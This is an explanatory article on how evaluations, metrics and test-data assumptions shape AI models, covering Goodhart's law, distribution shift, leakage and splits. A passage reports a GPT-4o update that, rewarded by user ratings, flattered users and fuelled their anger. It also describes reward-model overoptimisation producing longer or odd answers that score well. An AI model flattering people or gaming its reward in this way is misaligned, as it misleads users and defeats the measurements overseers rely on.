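# How assumptions about unseen data and the choice of metric shape AI models

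## How an evaluation influences the design of a model

An evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI) model is a procedure for estimating how well the model does some kind of work. An evaluator collects examples, runs the model on them and applies a metric, a rule that turns the model's outputs into a score, such as the share of questions it gets right. Many evaluations also set a requirement the model must meet, such as a minimum score or a limit on cost. A benchmark is a published set of test examples, with a metric and a scoring procedure, that researchers and companies use to compare models.

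Developers keep the versions of a model that score well on an evaluation and look for training data that will raise the next score, so an error in the evaluation can become a feature of the model. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 110 critical studies of benchmarking and describes benchmarks as a continuous influence on how developers train, adapt and apply their models.

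### Training, validation and test data

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A large language model, which writes text, can have billions of them. Training adjusts the parameters until the model's outputs fit a set of examples, the training data. But a model can fit those examples by memorising them and then do badly on anything new, which statisticians call overfitting. Developers therefore keep some data out of training. While building the model, they use a validation set to compare versions that differ in, for example, the number of layers or how far each training step moves the parameters. They score the finished model on a test set, which should represent the deployment data, the inputs the model will receive in real use.

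The European Union's AI Act makes the same distinctions in law. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines training data as data used to fit the learnable parameters, and validation data as data used to tune everything else about the learning process. Testing data are used for an independent evaluation to confirm the system's "expected performance" before it goes on the market.

Developers keep the test set separate from the validation set so that the final measurement is independent of the choices they made while building the model. A developer who compares fifty versions on the validation set and keeps the best has fitted that set slightly, even without training on it, because the best version's lead is partly luck. The test set gives an unbiased figure only if the developer hasn't used it to choose anything. Researchers are less strict in practice. In *The Emerging Science of Machine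 Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems recalls that the advice from statistics was to lock test sets in a vault, while machine-learning researchers put them on the internet, and he argues that benchmarks have worked anyway.

### Expected score and measured score

An evaluator wants to know the model's average score over all the inputs it will meet in use, and gets its average score over a finite list. Write f for the model, x for an input, y for the right answer and m for the metric:

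| | Formula | What the average covers |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score (wanted) | S(f) = E[ m(f(x), y) ] | the deployment data |
| Measured score (obtained) | Ŝ(f) = (1/n) · Σ m(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) | the n examples in the test set |

The E stands for expected value: an average in which each input counts as often as it turns up.

A model's test score will differ from its true accuracy by chance alone. If the true accuracy is 90% and the test has 500 questions, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500), or 1.3 percentage points, and a 95% interval extends about 2.6 points either way. Four times as many questions would halve the interval. The score also differs from accuracy in deployment when the test has a different mixture of cases from the deployment data, and adding questions from the same wrong mixture doesn't correct this.

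In its *New Report* of February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology draws a related distinction between benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. The margin of error is larger for generalized accuracy because it includes the variation that comes from which questions happened to be in the benchmark. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Even generalized accuracy equals the expected score on deployment inputs only if those inputs resemble the benchmark's questions, and an evaluator can't determine that from the formulas.

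### How scores reach the model

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that developers in effect optimise scores throughout development, when they select data, architectures and algorithms.

An evaluation influences a model most directly when it serves as the training objective, the quantity that the training algorithm raises or lowers by adjusting the model's parameters. Language models first learn to predict the next piece of text. Many later go through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a reward signal scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model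 flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to weaken the main reward signal, which had been holding this behaviour in check, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

An evaluation can also influence a model less directly, through its training data. Developers commonly try a filter for web text, train a model, look at its benchmark scores and adjust the filter. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), by researchers at Apple, replaced this trial and error with an explicit procedure. They converted benchmark examples and a sample of 10 million web documents into lists of numbers that place similar texts close together, ranked the documents by closeness to the benchmarks, and trained a simple classifier to extend the ranking to the whole collection. By default,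 they kept the top 10% of the text. They used only the benchmarks' training examples and removed overlaps with the test questions. Across more than 500 models, the method matched the performance of a strong existing filter with slightly under half the computation. But models aimed at the ten standard benchmarks had narrower abilities outside them, while models aimed at 39 other, more varied benchmarks stayed competitive on the standard ten.

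Developers also use evaluations to choose a model's architecture and settings. Hardt describes how researchers for years used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes, to search for promising network designs before scaling them up. More recently, the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence tested batch size (the amount of text a model processes between parameter updates) for K2-Horizon, its family of six open language models. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that in small trial models of three widths, halving the batch cut the prediction error on training data by 2.7%, 5.1% and 3.4%. On validation data, the error fell by only 1.1% and 0.4% at two widths and rose slightly at the third. The team halved the planned batch for its largest model. The difference between the training and validation results helps show why developers keep validation data.

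Finally, evaluations influence which version of a model a developer releases. OpenAI's internal evaluations of a GPT-4o update generally looked good and users in a small trial liked it, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI relied on the positive results and released the update, then began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout. Public rankings give developers a further incentive to choose versions by score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) counted 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models. The Arena let favoured companies test variants privately and did not require them to publish every score.

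### Selection without training on the test

It is tempting to think that a test can't shape a model so long as its questions stay out of the training data. K2-Horizon is a good case against this. The K2 Team searched its training data for overlap with 208 benchmarks. For the 18 on which it reports results, it deleted every document that matched closely, more than 88,000 of them. (Paraphrased or translated questions would have escaped the search.)

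Then the team used benchmark scores to choose the models' training data. It compared three candidate mixes of the same sources. One gave 36.8% of its tokens (pieces of text) to web pages and 4.1% to instruction-style data, another gave them 23.0% and 13.1%, and a third put more weight on mathematics. For each mix, the team trained 33 small models, fitted curves showing how prediction error falls with model size and amount of data, and extended the curves to the sizes it planned to build. It then used a regression fitted on earlier runs to convert the predicted errors into predicted scores on 13 benchmarks.

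In real training runs with 1.5 billion parameters, the instruction-heavy mix had the highest mean score, 40.5, and the web-heavy mix the lowest, 36.6. The prediction for a model of 31.2 billion parameters reversed the order, with 57.4 for the web-heavy mix, 56.7 for the mathematical one and 55.1 for the instruction-heavy one. The team chose the web-heavy mix based on this prediction, which extrapolates to about 20 times the size of the largest model used to fit it and 340 times the largest amount of training text. All the production models descend from the web-heavy mix, so they can't be used to compare it with the other two mixes at full size.

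Whether or not the prediction was right, benchmark scores decided which mix was used, and the team had taken care to delete the questions from many of the 13 benchmarks. A choice among three mixes carries less than two bits of information about the tests, far too little to reveal their answers, but it determined the make-up of the 22 trillion tokens on which four of the six models trained. The choice of benchmarks probably mattered too. The mathematical mix trailed by only 0.7 points overall and had the best predicted scores on the two mathematics competitions among the 13, so a list with a few more competitions might have produced a different family of models.

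### A worked example

Suppose a developer must choose between two finished models. Model A scores 95% on common cases and 60% on rare ones. Model B scores 90% and 85%. If r is the share of rare cases, A's overall score is 95 − 35r and B's is 90 − 5r.

| Share of rare cases | Model A | Model B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91.5% | 89.5% | A |
| One in six | 89.2% | 89.2% | tie |
| 40% | 81% | 88% | B |

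Model A leads by 5 points on common cases and model B leads by 25 on rare ones, so B has the higher overall score when rare cases make up more than 5 / (5 + 25) = 1/6 of the total. A developer whose test set has 10% rare cases will release A. If the real share is 40%, users get a model that is seven points worse than B, even though neither model trained on the test questions and every test score is correct.

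The proportion of rare cases also affects what the developer works on next. If it is 10%, one more point of accuracy on common cases raises overall accuracy by 0.9 points, while one more point on rare cases raises it by 0.1, so the same improvement counts nine times as much on common cases. At 40%, the gains are 0.6 and 0.4. An assumption about the data thus influences how engineers spend their time, often without anyone having decided that it should.

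### Goodhart's law

The general principle behind such cases is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, he warned that a pattern found in past statistics is likely to break down once somebody uses it "for control purposes". The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) points out that this covers several mechanisms. In the paper's simplest set-up, a decision-maker cares about a goal G but can observe only a proxy M, and accepts whatever scores above some threshold on M. For AI, M is the measured score and G is how useful the model is in practice.

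In the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, the metric M equals the goal G plus noise, so selecting for a high M also selects for lucky noise. A developer who picks the top scorer among 27 equally good versions will overestimate it by about two standard errors on average, if the errors are independent and normally distributed. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable, whereas *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of intelligent agents, treats it as the easiest variant to beat, using Bayesian statistics. These views are compatible because a Bayesian correction fixes the estimate of the winner's quality but can't show whether the runner-up was really the better model. If true quality and noise have equal variance, for example, the correction halves the winner's lead over the average.

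Extremal effects appear when optimisation pushes M into a region where its old relationship with G no longer holds. The formula relating them may be too simple to hold outside the range where it was fitted, or the world may actually behave differently beyond some point. For example, if a reward model (a program that predicts human ratings) learned from ordinary answers, heavy training against it can drive a language model towards odd text that gets high predicted ratings but that human raters would not like.

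The causal variant occurs when a developer optimises for something that correlates with quality but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to favour length. Selecting answers by its score then produces longer answers of the same quality.

Adversarial effects need a second party with its own goals. For example, a company that wants the top place on a leaderboard can submit many versions of its model and publish only the best result. The statistics are the same as in the regressional variant, but the company is exploiting noise in someone else's measurement. Manheim and Garrabrant note that the variants often occur together.

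How much harm comes from optimising a metric depends on the metric's errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which optimising the metric further does not help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. The paper proves that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between metric and goal, with long tails making the law more likely to apply. A metric that is always slightly wrong may therefore be safer to optimise than one that is nearly always right but occasionally very wrong.

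### Three sources of distortion

The variants of Goodhart's law describe what happens when a model is optimized for a metric. An evaluator also needs to know which part of the evaluation was at fault, and models A and B can illustrate three different faults.

One is a wrong assumption about the data: the evaluator expected 10% rare cases and users brought 40%.

A metric can also differ from what users value. Suppose the assumption that 10% of cases are rare is correct. In 1,000 cases, model A then makes 45 errors on common cases and 40 on rare ones, while model B makes 90 and 15. If an error on a rare case does more than 1.8 times the harm of an error on a common one, as it easily might when the rare cases are medical emergencies, B does less harm in total, even though A has higher accuracy.

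The remaining fault is an incomplete requirement. Suppose the buyer requires at least 90% accuracy overall but sets no minimum for rare cases. If 10% of cases are rare, A passes and B fails, although A gets 40% of the rare cases wrong. If the buyer also requires at least 80% accuracy on rare cases, A fails too, and the developer has to build a third model.

Real failures can combine these faults. In the GPT-4o update, the thumbs-up metric differed from what was good for users, and OpenAI's conditions for launch did not include a test for sycophancy. Collecting more of the same ratings, even from the right users, would have corrected neither fault.

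## Stating what the deployment data will look like

The ranking of models A and B in the previous section reversed because the evaluator expected rare cases to make up 10% of inputs, but they made up 40% of what users brought. An evaluator can make such mistakes easier to find, though not rule them out, by writing down before choosing a test who will use the model, what inputs they will give it, and how those inputs may differ from the data already available.

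### Objectives and conditions of use

*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026) announced NIST's draft guide, AI 800-2. The guide divides evaluation into three stages: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. In the first stage, evaluators record what they want to measure and how people will use the results. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark Testing*, they should also record what each benchmark measures, and whether it matches the objective directly or is only a proxy for it. NIST does not appear to have issued a final version by early December 2026.

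In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of institutes from nine countries and the European Union, completed *Best Practice*, a guide that builds on the NIST draft. The network advises outside evaluators to settle the purpose of the evaluation, then define the construct, meaning the specific ability they want to measure, such as answering graduate-level science questions. They should also state what the definition leaves out. The network also asks for external validity, which means that test results carry over to real conditions. To evaluate an assistant for customers, for example, an evaluator should approximate how customers phrase their requests and how difficult their tasks are. Where no published benchmark fits, an organisation can use NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft four-stage method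 for building an assessment from the organisation's own objectives.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) treats a benchmark score as a measurement and argues that a claim about a model follows only from that measurement together with some assumptions, which is a logical reason to write the assumptions down. Even the modest claim that a model will do as well on new examples as on the test requires a large test set that the developer hasn't used, with examples drawn independently from the same distribution as the new ones. (A distribution describes how often each combination of input and right answer turns up.) An evaluator can ask how a developer trained a model and can count the test examples, but nobody can sample next year's inputs, so the evaluator has to assume that they will come from the same distribution.

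### The same distribution

Suppose an energy supplier wants a model to sort customers' messages into urgent and routine ones, and its staff have labelled an archive of last summer's messages. The simplest assumption is that future messages will come from the same distribution as the archive. This may be reasonable for next summer's messages if the supplier keeps the same customers and rules. The developer should then minimise the average risk:

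R(f) = E[ ℓ(f(X), Y) ], averaging over the archive's distribution P

This is the expected score from the previous section, with the metric replaced by a loss ℓ, which penalises wrong outputs. X is a message and Y is its correct label. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, R(f) is the error rate. Developers approximate R(f) with the average loss over their training examples and minimise that average, a method called empirical risk minimisation. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) points out that using this method means assuming that training and test examples share a distribution, an assumption it calls untestable.

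### A different mix of inputs

Now suppose that 10% of the archived messages came through the supplier's app and 90% by email, and that the supplier expects the app's share to grow to 40%. App messages are shorter and harder to classify, but any given message deserves the same label as before. Statisticians call this covariate shift: the distribution of inputs changes while the relation between input and right answer stays the same. The evaluator can correct for it by weighting each example by its expected frequency in use, divided by its frequency in the data:

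R_w(f) = (1/n) · Σ w(xᵢ) · ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where w(x) = Q(x) / P(x)

Here Q is the distribution of inputs in deployment. Each app message gets a weight of 0.4 / 0.1 = 4 and each email gets 0.6 / 0.9 = 2/3. If the developer also uses these weights in training, an error on an app message counts six times as much as an error on an email.

The correction makes the score less precise because a few app messages now account for much of it. A common approximation for the effective size of a weighted sample is (Σw)² / Σw². For a test of 500 messages, 50 of them from the app, this gives 250, so the weighted score is about as precise as an unweighted score from 250 messages. Weighting also can't make up for missing inputs. If no customer in the archive sent a photograph, the supplier has to collect some before it can learn how the model handles them.

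### A different frequency of outcomes

More messages are urgent in winter. If urgent messages still look like earlier urgent messages, and routine ones like earlier routine ones, only the frequency of the outcomes has changed, which statisticians call label shift. The developer can then recalibrate the model, adjusting its probabilities without retraining it. Bayes' rule gives the adjustment:

new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

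where π is the share of urgent messages in the archive and π′ is the share in use. If the share rises from 2% to 10%, the odds go up by a factor of 5.4. A message to which the model gave a 20% probability of being urgent has odds of 0.25, which become 1.36, or a probability of 58%. If staff look at once at everything above 50%, they would have left this message waiting without the correction. The order of the messages from least to most urgent doesn't change, so an evaluator who scores only the ranking would not notice the problem.

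Recalibration works only if the original probabilities were accurate and winter emergencies resemble summer ones. If customers report smells of gas in summer but broken boilers in winter, the supplier needs winter examples.

### A different right answer for the same input

Suppose that in December the supplier decides to treat messages from households with a baby and no heating as urgent, where staff used to mark them as routine. Customers write the same messages, but the right label has changed. This is concept shift, or concept drift when it happens gradually. Weighting the archive won't help because some of its labels are now wrong. The developer has to relabel examples and retrain the model, or update the supplier's rules if the model is a language model that reads them as part of its instructions.

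An evaluator who expects such changes should plan to monitor the model after release. In its March 2026 report AI 800-4, NIST lists tracking drift and unforeseen outputs among the reasons to monitor AI systems in use. If the supplier only compared new messages with old ones statistically, it would detect growth in app traffic but miss the December rule, since the messages themselves would look the same. To catch that, staff would have to label a fresh sample periodically and compare their labels with the model's.

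### An unknown mix of groups

Sometimes an evaluator can name the groups of users but not their shares. The supplier may be about to take over a competitor without knowing how many of the new customers write in Polish or Turkish. It can then minimise the worst-group risk:

R_max(f) = max over groups g of E[ ℓ(f(X), Y) | G = g ]

Minimising the largest group risk protects against every possible mix of the groups. If the groups have shares π_g, the overall risk is Σ π_g R_g, a weighted average of the group risks, so it can't exceed the largest of them. One way to train for this goal is group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which gives more weight to groups with larger errors as training proceeds. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes the NIST draft's remark that "high-stakes risk assessments may focus on best- or worst-case behavior",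 which allows for a similar objective.

The drawback is that a single group can determine the whole design, even if it is tiny or its labels are poor. Chance also affects the result more. If the test includes 50 Turkish messages and the model gets 80% of them right, the standard error is 5.7 percentage points, and among many small groups, the one with the lowest score will often have scored low by chance. An evaluator who has some idea of each group's share of the deployment data should use it. If Turkish messages will make up between 5% and 20% of the total, the supplier can minimise the largest overall risk within that range and ignore the possibility that everybody writes in Turkish.

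### Inputs that react to the model

A model can also change the data it is used on. Suppose the supplier's app shows a forecast of the wait on its telephone line. Callers used to wait 30 minutes on a typical Monday. When the app shows a forecast of p minutes, some people put off their call, and the actual wait falls to 30 − 0.5p. A forecast of 30 minutes, which matched the past data, therefore produces a wait of 15. If the developer retrains the model on the new data, it forecasts 15 and callers wait 22.5 minutes. The next wait is 18.75 minutes, and after more rounds the forecast and the wait settle at 20. But if callers reacted so strongly that the coefficient was above 1 instead of 0.5, each round of retraining would increase the error.

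Researchers call this performative prediction. They write the risk as an average over P_f, the distribution that arises when model f is in use:

R_perf(f) = E[ ℓ(f(X), Y) ], averaging over P_f

The model now affects both the loss and the data, so an evaluator can't measure this risk on stored examples alone. A trial with real users helps, but a small trial can understate the model's effect on the data. If only a tenth of callers see the forecast of 30 minutes, and they react as before, the wait falls only to 28.5 minutes and the forecast looks nearly right.

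In strategic classification, people change their inputs to get a better decision. Once customers learn that the word "emergency" brings a reply within the hour, some will put it in questions about their bills. The word was an excellent sign of urgency in the archive but becomes a poor one because the supplier relies on it, which is an example of Goodhart's law. The supplier can give more weight to evidence that is hard to fake, such as a smart meter reading.

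The supplier could also raise its threshold for a quick reply. If each extra point on the model's urgency scale takes a customer c units of effort, and a quick reply is worth v units of effort to them, customers will add up to v/c points, and the supplier can raise the threshold by that amount. But people with real emergencies who describe them plainly may then score below it.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

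Even if an evaluator describes the deployment data correctly, an ordinary test may not show which model will perform well on them. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified if it can return many models that score about equally well on new examples from the training distribution. Which of these models the developer gets depends on arbitrary details such as the random seed, a number that determines the model's starting parameters, among other things.

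One of their examples is a simple model of an epidemic, in which β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early data determine this difference but not β or D separately. If the growth rate is 0.1 per day, for instance, β = 0.3 and D = 5 fit the data as well as β = 0.15 and D = 20. But the five-day illness peaks with about 6% of the population infected at once, and the twenty-day illness with 30%. In the researchers' simulation, two forecasts that fitted the early data identically had peaks that differed by orders of magnitude.

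D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in real genetic data. Many genetic variants usually occur together in clusters, so a researcher predicting a trait can choose any variant to represent its cluster. The team made 1,000 predictors of pressure inside the eye, each with a different choice of representatives, using data from a mostly British population in the UK Biobank. The predictors had similar errors on British test data. Their errors varied far more on people whom the study classed as "non-British", and a predictor's rank on the British data hardly predicted its rank on this group. The rank correlation was 0.135 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.20), where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. A standard rule for choosing variants did slightly better than random choice on the British data and no better on the non-British data.

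Test scores can still be useful. All 1,000 predictors scored about the same on British data, and one wouldn't expect such tiny differences to predict much. When models differ greatly in test accuracy, the better one might well remain better under shift.

The researchers then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard neural network for classifying images, changing only the random seed. On ImageNet, a large benchmark of photographs, the copies scored 75.9%, give or take 0.11 points. Thirty versions of a larger model scored 86.2%, give or take 0.09. These nearly identical scores left it substantially unclear how the models would perform on shifted images. The researchers also found underspecification in medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

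Underspecification needs a different remedy from a more familiar failure, in which the training data reward the wrong solution. D'Amour and colleagues describe a case of the familiar failure, a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Because the ink helped to predict the label in the training data, every model with the best possible test score would have used it and would do badly on skin without ink. When a process is underspecified, however, some of the models that score equally well may be fine, and a developer can look for them with further tests.

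The researchers use three kinds of stress test. A stratified test compares scores across subgroups, such as emails and app messages. A shifted test uses data that differ from the training data in a chosen way, such as winter messages. In a contrastive test, the evaluator makes an edit that shouldn't change the output, such as removing the word "emergency" from a report of a gas leak, and checks whether the output changes. If several copies of a model differ widely on one of these tests, the evaluator knows that the ordinary test has left that behaviour to chance.

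Recent evidence suggests that accuracy leaves out a lot in current systems too. In more than 500 benchmark runs, researchers at Princeton University evaluated 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. The agents often coped with technical faults, such as a connection timing out, but could fail when someone worded the same request differently. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while an overall measure of reliability improved only marginally. The 14 models differ in far more than their random seeds, so the study can't show how much of the unreliability comes from underspecification. But it does support testing a model on rephrased requests before trusting its average score.

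### Choosing a model for an unseen domain

Stress tests require some idea of what the shift will be. Researchers in domain generalisation try to rely on less knowledge of it. They train a model on several sources of data, called domains, and want it to work on another that they have never seen, such as cartoons after training on photographs and paintings. By 2020 they had proposed dozens of training methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks to compare eight of them with plain empirical risk minimisation on seven image datasets.

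They also varied the rule for choosing among differently configured versions of a model. This choice is difficult because the developer has no validation data from the unseen domain, and each rule depends on an assumption about that domain.

| Selection rule | Assumption about the new domain | Accuracy of the plain method | Range across all nine methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on validation data from the training domains | It resembles the training domains | 67.0% | 65.5–67.2% |
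| Best average score when each training domain is left out in turn | It differs from them as they differ from one another | 63.8% | 61.1–64.7% |
| Best score on validation data from the new domain | None, since the developer has a sample | 68.9% | 68.2–69.4% |

No special method beat the plain one by more than a point on average under any selection rule, but changing the rule changed the plain method's accuracy by up to 5.1 points. Much of that change came from Colored MNIST, an artificial dataset in which the relation between a digit's colour and its correct label varies from domain to domain. On the other six datasets, the selection rule mattered about as much as the method. The plain method's average varied by 2.0 points across the three rules, and the nine methods differed by 1.9 points when the developer selected on the training domains.

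On Colored MNIST, whether a method seemed to work depended on the selection rule. Invariant risk minimisation, designed for changing relations of this kind, scored 51.8% with selection on the training domains, against 52.0% for the plain method. With selection on the new domain, it scored 70.2% against 58.5%. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) offers an explanation: the validation data contain the same misleading correlation as the training data, so developers who rely on them pick models that exploit it.

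Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider selection on the new domain an unfair way to compare methods, since it uses data the methods are supposed to do without, but their result is encouraging for a developer with a product to release. With only 20 looks per method at the new domain's validation data, the plain method's accuracy rose by 1.9 points, whereas the best special method without such data gained 0.2. These are image classifiers from 2020, and the exact gains may not carry over to language models. Still, a supplier that can label a few hundred winter messages should probably do that before trying an elaborate training method.

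### The cost of assuming too much or too little

Preparing for the worst case can reduce accuracy. In the same experiments, when models were selected on the training domains, group DRO averaged 65.5% and the plain method 67.0%. Most of the gap came from DomainNet, a large collection of images in several styles, where group DRO scored 33.7% and the plain method 41.2%. Group DRO protects against an unknown mix of known groups, but the experiments tested models on a group missing from the training data. A developer who assumes the wrong kind of shift can therefore lose accuracy and gain little protection.

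Assuming too little shift can do more harm than assuming too much. On Colored MNIST, a developer who selected an invariant risk minimisation model as though the new domain resembled the old ones lost 18 points. Researchers built Colored MNIST as an extreme case to show this problem, but the losses can be lopsided in ordinary cases too. In the two-model example, wrongly choosing A loses up to 25 points, while wrongly choosing B loses at most 5.

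An evaluator can weigh the two errors with a rough probability. Let q be the chance that the shift happens, a the accuracy that the robust model loses if it doesn't, and b the accuracy that it saves if it does. The robust model has the higher expected accuracy when q · b > (1 − q) · a, or q > a / (a + b). If the robust model loses 2 points in normal months and saves 12 after a takeover, the supplier should prefer it when the chance of a takeover is above one in seven. The estimate of q may be little better than a guess, but writing it down lets colleagues question it.

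### A deployment statement

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, suggests actions that suit this purpose. *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), lists several, including testing a system in conditions similar to the expected ones and documenting how the test setting differs from the place of use. A deployment statement can document these differences on a single page. The one below is for the energy supplier's model, and its entries are specific enough for staff to check later whether they were wrong.

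| Question | Entry | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|---|
| What decision depends on the result? | Whether the model sorts messages from 1 November | Tests the complete system, including the threshold for "urgent" |
| What does the test measure? | Agreement with the duty team's rules on urgency; it leaves out the quality of replies | Has two members of staff label each test message |
| Who will use it, and on what inputs? | Household customers writing by email or app, without photographs | Sends any message with a photograph to staff |
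| What data are in hand? | 10,000 messages from June to August; 10% from the app, 2% urgent | Keeps 500 out of training for the test |
| How will the mix change? | The app's share will rise to about 40% | Reweights by channel and collects more app messages |
| How will outcomes change? | About 10% of winter messages will be urgent, with more broken boilers | Labels 300 messages from last winter, then recalibrates |
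| Will any right answers change? | Yes: from 1 December, no heating with a baby at home is urgent | Relabels the affected examples and retrains |
| What is unknown? | The share of Turkish messages after the takeover, probably 5–20% | Minimises the largest risk within that range |
| How might people react? | Customers may learn to write "emergency" | Adds the word to routine messages and removes it from urgent ones |
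| What could an average score hide? | Differences between copies of the model | Trains five copies and compares them on app, winter and Turkish messages |
| When will staff revise this page? | If the app's share passes 50%, or accuracy falls by more than 5 points | Has staff label 300 random messages a month |

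## Drawing a test set that matches the assumption

The energy supplier's deployment statement reserves 500 of the 10,000 archived messages for the test but doesn't specify which 500. The supplier could pick them at random, or hold back every message from certain customers or from the last days of August. A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another, so the choice determines what the score is evidence for.

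### From a statement to a sample

An evaluator can identify what will be new when the model is in use and make the same thing new in the test. The supplier's model will read messages from a later season, so the test messages should be later than the training messages. After the takeover, it will also read messages from customers who are not in its training data. To measure how well it handles these customers, the supplier has to keep all of each customer's messages in either the training set or the test set.

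The evaluator also has to decide how many examples of each kind to take. Since 2% of the summer messages are urgent, a random sample of 500 would contain about ten urgent ones. If the model caught eight of them, the 95% interval for its true detection rate would run from about 44% to 97%, which is too wide to be useful. The supplier could instead draw 100 urgent and 400 routine messages, then weight the results to match the shares it expects in use. This would leave only half of the archive's 200 urgent messages for training.

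### Random, grouped and time-based splits

Most test sets come from one of three ways of dividing the data.

| Split | What the evaluator does | Claim the score supports | Shortcuts that still pay off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Assigns each example to training or test by lot | The model handles new examples from the same sources and period | Recognising a patient, an author or a near-duplicate; using examples from just before and after |
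| Grouped | Puts all examples from one patient, hospital, molecule family or author on the same side | The model handles new groups of that kind | Anything the groups have in common, such as one hospital's scanner when the groups are patients |
| Time-based | Trains on earlier examples and tests on later ones | The model handles the next period | Recognising people who appear in both periods |

Whether a shortcut is a problem depends on the deployment statement. If the same customers will keep writing, it is useful for the model to learn their habits, and the shortcut misleads the supplier only about future customers.

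In medicine, claims about a model's accuracy are nearly always about new patients, and a random split can inflate the score by putting data from the same patient in both the training and test sets. *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* (Ugail, Wirt and Howard, 2026) used recordings of electrical brain activity from 63 people, 33 of whom had major depression, cut into 8,267 two-second segments. A model's diagnoses looked more accurate when the segments were split at random than when each person's segments were kept together. Brain recordings differ from person to person in stable ways, and in another dataset the researchers could identify people across sessions months apart. A model can therefore identify a person in the test set and reuse their diagnosis from the training data, without having learned anything about depression.

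The evaluator must also choose the right group. *Classification of major depressive disorder*, a study of brain scans from many sites, compared two ways of dividing the data. One balanced age and sex and spread every site across all parts of the data, so a model could exploit differences between sites. The other kept each site in one part, so the model was tested on sites absent from its training data.

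Chemists often group molecules by scaffold, the core structure that remains after removing the side chains. But Suárez-Barro, Vidal Aguiar and Lama Penín (2026), in *Benchmarking graph-based models for in-silico toxicity prediction in drug discovery*, point out that two scaffolds can be nearly identical even when one is in the training set and the other is in the test set.

### Leakage

Leakage occurs when information from the test set gets into the training data. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) examined 100 datasets used to compare models on tabular data (data in rows and columns) and found leaks in 11. In one, the task is to predict the number of shared bicycles in use at a given hour from the time and the weather. A random split puts neighbouring hours in the training data, so a model can estimate demand at 3 p.m. from demand at 2 and 4, which someone forecasting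 next week's demand wouldn't know. Another contains records of the same Facebook posts at different times, and a random split puts records of the same post in both the training and test sets.

Leakage can also happen while a developer prepares the data. Suppose the supplier's developer uses all 10,000 labels to find the 200 words that best predict urgency, and only then sets the test messages aside. The test labels have influenced the model, although it never trained on a test message. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, a review, recommends selecting features, rescaling values and filling in missing values using the training data alone. It also recommends checking for leaks at every level where examples can be related, including patient, visit, image, site and time.

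When the test set is already fixed, a developer can remove its near-duplicates from the training data instead. *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction* applies this to models that predict how strongly a molecule binds to a protein. The researchers deleted every training example that resembled one in the standard benchmark and retrained several models. Two that had been among the best, Pafnucy and GenScore, did markedly worse, while the researchers' own model still performed well. A later section covers contamination of public benchmarks, which is the same problem in training data too large for anyone to read.

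### When the split changes the winner

If a poor split raised every model's score by the same amount, developers would still choose the right model. Rubachev and colleagues tested whether it does. Of the older datasets without other faults, 53 might drift over time, but only 15 had the timestamps needed for a time-based split. They therefore assembled eight industrial datasets with timestamps, on tasks such as predicting loan defaults and delivery times. They made three time-based splits of these datasets and three random splits of the same sizes, then trained four kinds of model 15 times on each split.

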